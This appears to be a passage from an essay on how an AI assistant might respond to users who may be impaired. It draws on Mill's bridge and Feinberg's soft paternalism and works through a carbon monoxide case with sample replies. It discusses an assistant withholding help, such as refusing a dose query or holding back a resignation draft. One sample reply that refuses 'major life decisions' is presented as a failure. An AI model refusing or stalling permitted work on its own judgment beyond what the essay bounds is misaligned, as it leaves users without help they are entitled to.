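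The assistant should ask about something that an impaired person can report correctly, such as "Is anyone else at home feeling ill?" or "What have you taken today?" "Are you confused?" is less reliable because the answer depends on the user's insight into their own condition. A check gives stronger evidence because its result doesn't depend on the user's opinion of themselves. For example, the user can take a glucose reading, plug in a carbon monoxide detector or try to raise both arms in front of a mirror. To suggest a check, the assistant needs a particular cause in mind, and it should explain what a normal result would not rule out.

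Suggesting that the user get help from another person is probably the most underused of these responses. The assistant can do this without a diagnosis, and the other person can see the user's face, remember how they were yesterday and drive them to a hospital. For an unimpaired user, the suggestion causes little more than an awkward minute. But involving a partner who is abusive could put the user at risk, so the assistant should suggest "somebody you trust" and let the user choose.

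Urging the user to make an emergency call is less intrusive than texting their sister because it leaves the decision with the user, but a mistake has worse consequences. It therefore needs stronger evidence than its place in the table might suggest. The wording matters as much as the evidence threshold. A short order works best, as with the captain of Kalitta 66, so "Call an ambulance now" is better than a list of symptoms to watch for.

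When a user asks for help with something risky, the assistant should give more weight to the act than to the user's condition. Refusing to name a dose of Xanax for someone who has been drinking does almost no harm if he turns out to be sober, but refusing to book a flight may make a user miss his father's funeral. A delay should end once somebody has answered the question that prompted it, as with the temporary holds that brokers use. The assistant should also tell the user that it is delaying and why. In OpenAI's Iceland example, the approved reply left out the flights, and a user who notices that will search elsewhere without hearing why he might want to wait.

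Notifying a contact and calling emergency services both take the decision away from the user. Notifying a contact is easier to defend because the user agreed to it when well. An assistant usually doesn't have the user's address, which emergency services would need. Calling them makes sense mainly when a user describes a life-threatening problem but cannot call, perhaps because they can type but no longer speak.

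An assistant doesn't have to work through the list in order. If a user writes that one side of his face has dropped, the assistant already has enough evidence to urge an emergency call, and starting with a gentle question would waste time.

### Mill's bridge

In philosophy, paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Hard paternalism permits overriding even a free and well-informed choice. Soft paternalism permits interference only when the choice isn't really the person's own, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is.

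The classic example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the passer-by should warn the man and let him decide. He made an exception for anyone who is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

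Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, developed the idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Ignorance, drugs, illness and pressure can all make a choice less voluntary, and he thought that the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more clearly voluntary it should have to be. In his view, if a choice looks both dangerous and strange, others may step in briefly to find out whether it is voluntary. If it is, they must let the person go ahead, however foolish the choice seems.

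The argument supports much of what an assistant might do. The man who replaced salt with bromide wanted to season his food and did not intend to poison himself. Telling him what bromide does would have served his own aim, just as the passer-by serves the aim of the man at the bridge by stopping him. An assistant that asks a question first follows Feinberg's recommendation and interferes far less than someone who grabs a stranger's arm.

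Mill's bridge example gives weaker support to the stronger steps. His passer-by knows that the bridge is unsafe and stops one man. An assistant may have only a one-in-a-thousand suspicion, and a rule for it applies to millions of people, most of whom are fine. Asking whether a choice is voluntary also works badly if the only evidence is the person's word. A man with low blood sugar can sincerely insist that he wants to drive, so the assessment needs other evidence, such as a glucose reading or a coherent explanation.

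Trusted Contact partly avoids these problems because it relies on a decision the user made earlier. But someone might set it up in March and object to it in June. The later wish should count if the user is well, and the earlier one probably should if they are not, so the assistant still has to judge whether the user is well.

### Objections to being asked

Many people would find it condescending if an assistant answered a furious message by asking whether they felt all right. The question can sound like a way to avoid the complaint, especially to people who already struggle to be taken seriously. The assistant can reduce the insult by asking about facts and explaining why it is asking. If it says "Two of you are ill at once, so I want to rule out a gas leak," it treats the user as someone who can follow an argument.

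Stigma is harder to avoid. A user whose assistant remembers a diagnosis of bipolar disorder may find that it treats his cheerfulness after midnight as a possible sign of mania. He is more likely than most people to have a manic episode, so some extra attention is reasonable. But he may conclude that mentioning the diagnosis was a mistake and not tell the next assistant. One remedy is to let him decide, while he is well, which signs should prompt a question.

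The most serious objection is that an assistant might learn to treat any unusual view as a symptom. Converts, whistle-blowers and people who leave good jobs all make choices that puzzle the people around them. Feinberg's test is dangerous here because anyone who thinks a choice is foolish enough can call it involuntary. English law guards against this with its rule about unwise decisions. Even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in difficult mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time.

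An assistant could adopt a similar safeguard and respond to bodily symptoms, substances, lost sleep and sudden changes, but never to an opinion alone. It would then ask a conspiracy theorist with a new headache the same questions it would ask an accountant with one. This rule could miss someone like the Reddit tenant, who at first mentioned no symptoms, but an assistant could still ask about his memory without taking a view of his landlord.

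When a user expresses a strange belief but shows no other sign of trouble, the assistant can ask what would count against the belief. OpenAI's ChatGPT did this well when a user calmly mentioned that newscasters could read his thoughts. It asked whether he had ever been thinking of something they didn't mention. Asking this takes the belief seriously by testing it, and would be just as useful if he believed his employer was reading his emails.

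### A headache, a sick dog and a resignation

A man might ask his assistant on a winter evening for a resignation email that tells his boss exactly what he thinks of him. He has had a pounding headache all day, his partner has gone to bed feeling sick, and the dog has been throwing up. His boss has also just moved another deadline, and the man has had enough.

A good reply might read:

> Please do this before the email. You, your partner and the dog all being ill at once could mean carbon monoxide, which you can't see or smell. Wake your partner, take the dog and go outside now. Call the emergency services from there and tell them what you told me. Message me when you're out and I'll help with the resignation.

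A bad reply would give him what he asked for:

> I'm sorry you're all under the weather! Here's a firm but professional draft: "Dear Martin, after months of broken promises, I am resigning with immediate effect…" Would you like it angrier? And don't forget to drink plenty of water.

Another bad reply would notice that something was wrong with him and get the problem wrong:

> It sounds like you're very upset, and your judgment may be impaired. I can't help with major life decisions right now. Have you considered talking to a mental health professional about your anger?

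The cheerful draft is the more dangerous of the two because the user may enjoy it enough to spend another half hour indoors improving the insults. The assistant registered that everyone was ill but treated it as small talk, perhaps because the request was about something else.

The reply about his emotional state would count as a successful detection of impairment, but he would still be in the flat. It treats his anger as the symptom, although people with overbearing bosses are often angry, and it doesn't account for the sick dog. It is also insulting, so he is likely to close the chat window and write the email himself.

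The good reply makes no claim about his mind. It would be equally suitable if he had asked about something else, and he can follow it while still certain that he is thinking clearly. It describes the action in short sentences and gives one reason. The assistant also promises to return to the email, so he doesn't have to choose between going outside and getting help with his job.

Urging an emergency call is justified, though not by a wide margin. By the rough estimate given earlier, about one in 70,000 people who mention a headache has carbon monoxide poisoning. Suppose that 60% of poisoned people who live with a partner and a dog would report that both were ill, compared with one in 1,000 people in such households whose headache has another cause. That report would raise the chance of poisoning 600-fold, to about 1 in 120. With two people in danger, the break-even chance for an emergency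 call falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 200, which is below the estimated chance of poisoning. The dog's illness accounts for much of the increase, because couples often share a cold but seldom give it to a pet. Spoiled food or coincidence could still explain the symptoms, in which case the couple and their dog would have stood in the cold for a while.

If he answers that he is fine and just wants the resignation email, the assistant should repeat the instruction in even fewer words and ask him to wake his partner. It could fairly hold back the draft for a few minutes, because working on it would keep him indoors and a resignation can wait. If he replies that everyone is outside, the assistant has no further reason to withhold it.

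Once the fire crew has checked for gas, the assistant can consider his state of mind separately. If the crew found gas, the assistant could suggest saving the draft resignation until he has seen a doctor and slept. If they found nothing, it can mention once that he might prefer to send it in the morning, which is roughly the most OpenAI's current Spec would have it do. An assistant with access to his email should ask him to confirm before sending. But his boss may be as bad as he claims, and if he wants to resign that night, the assistant should help him.
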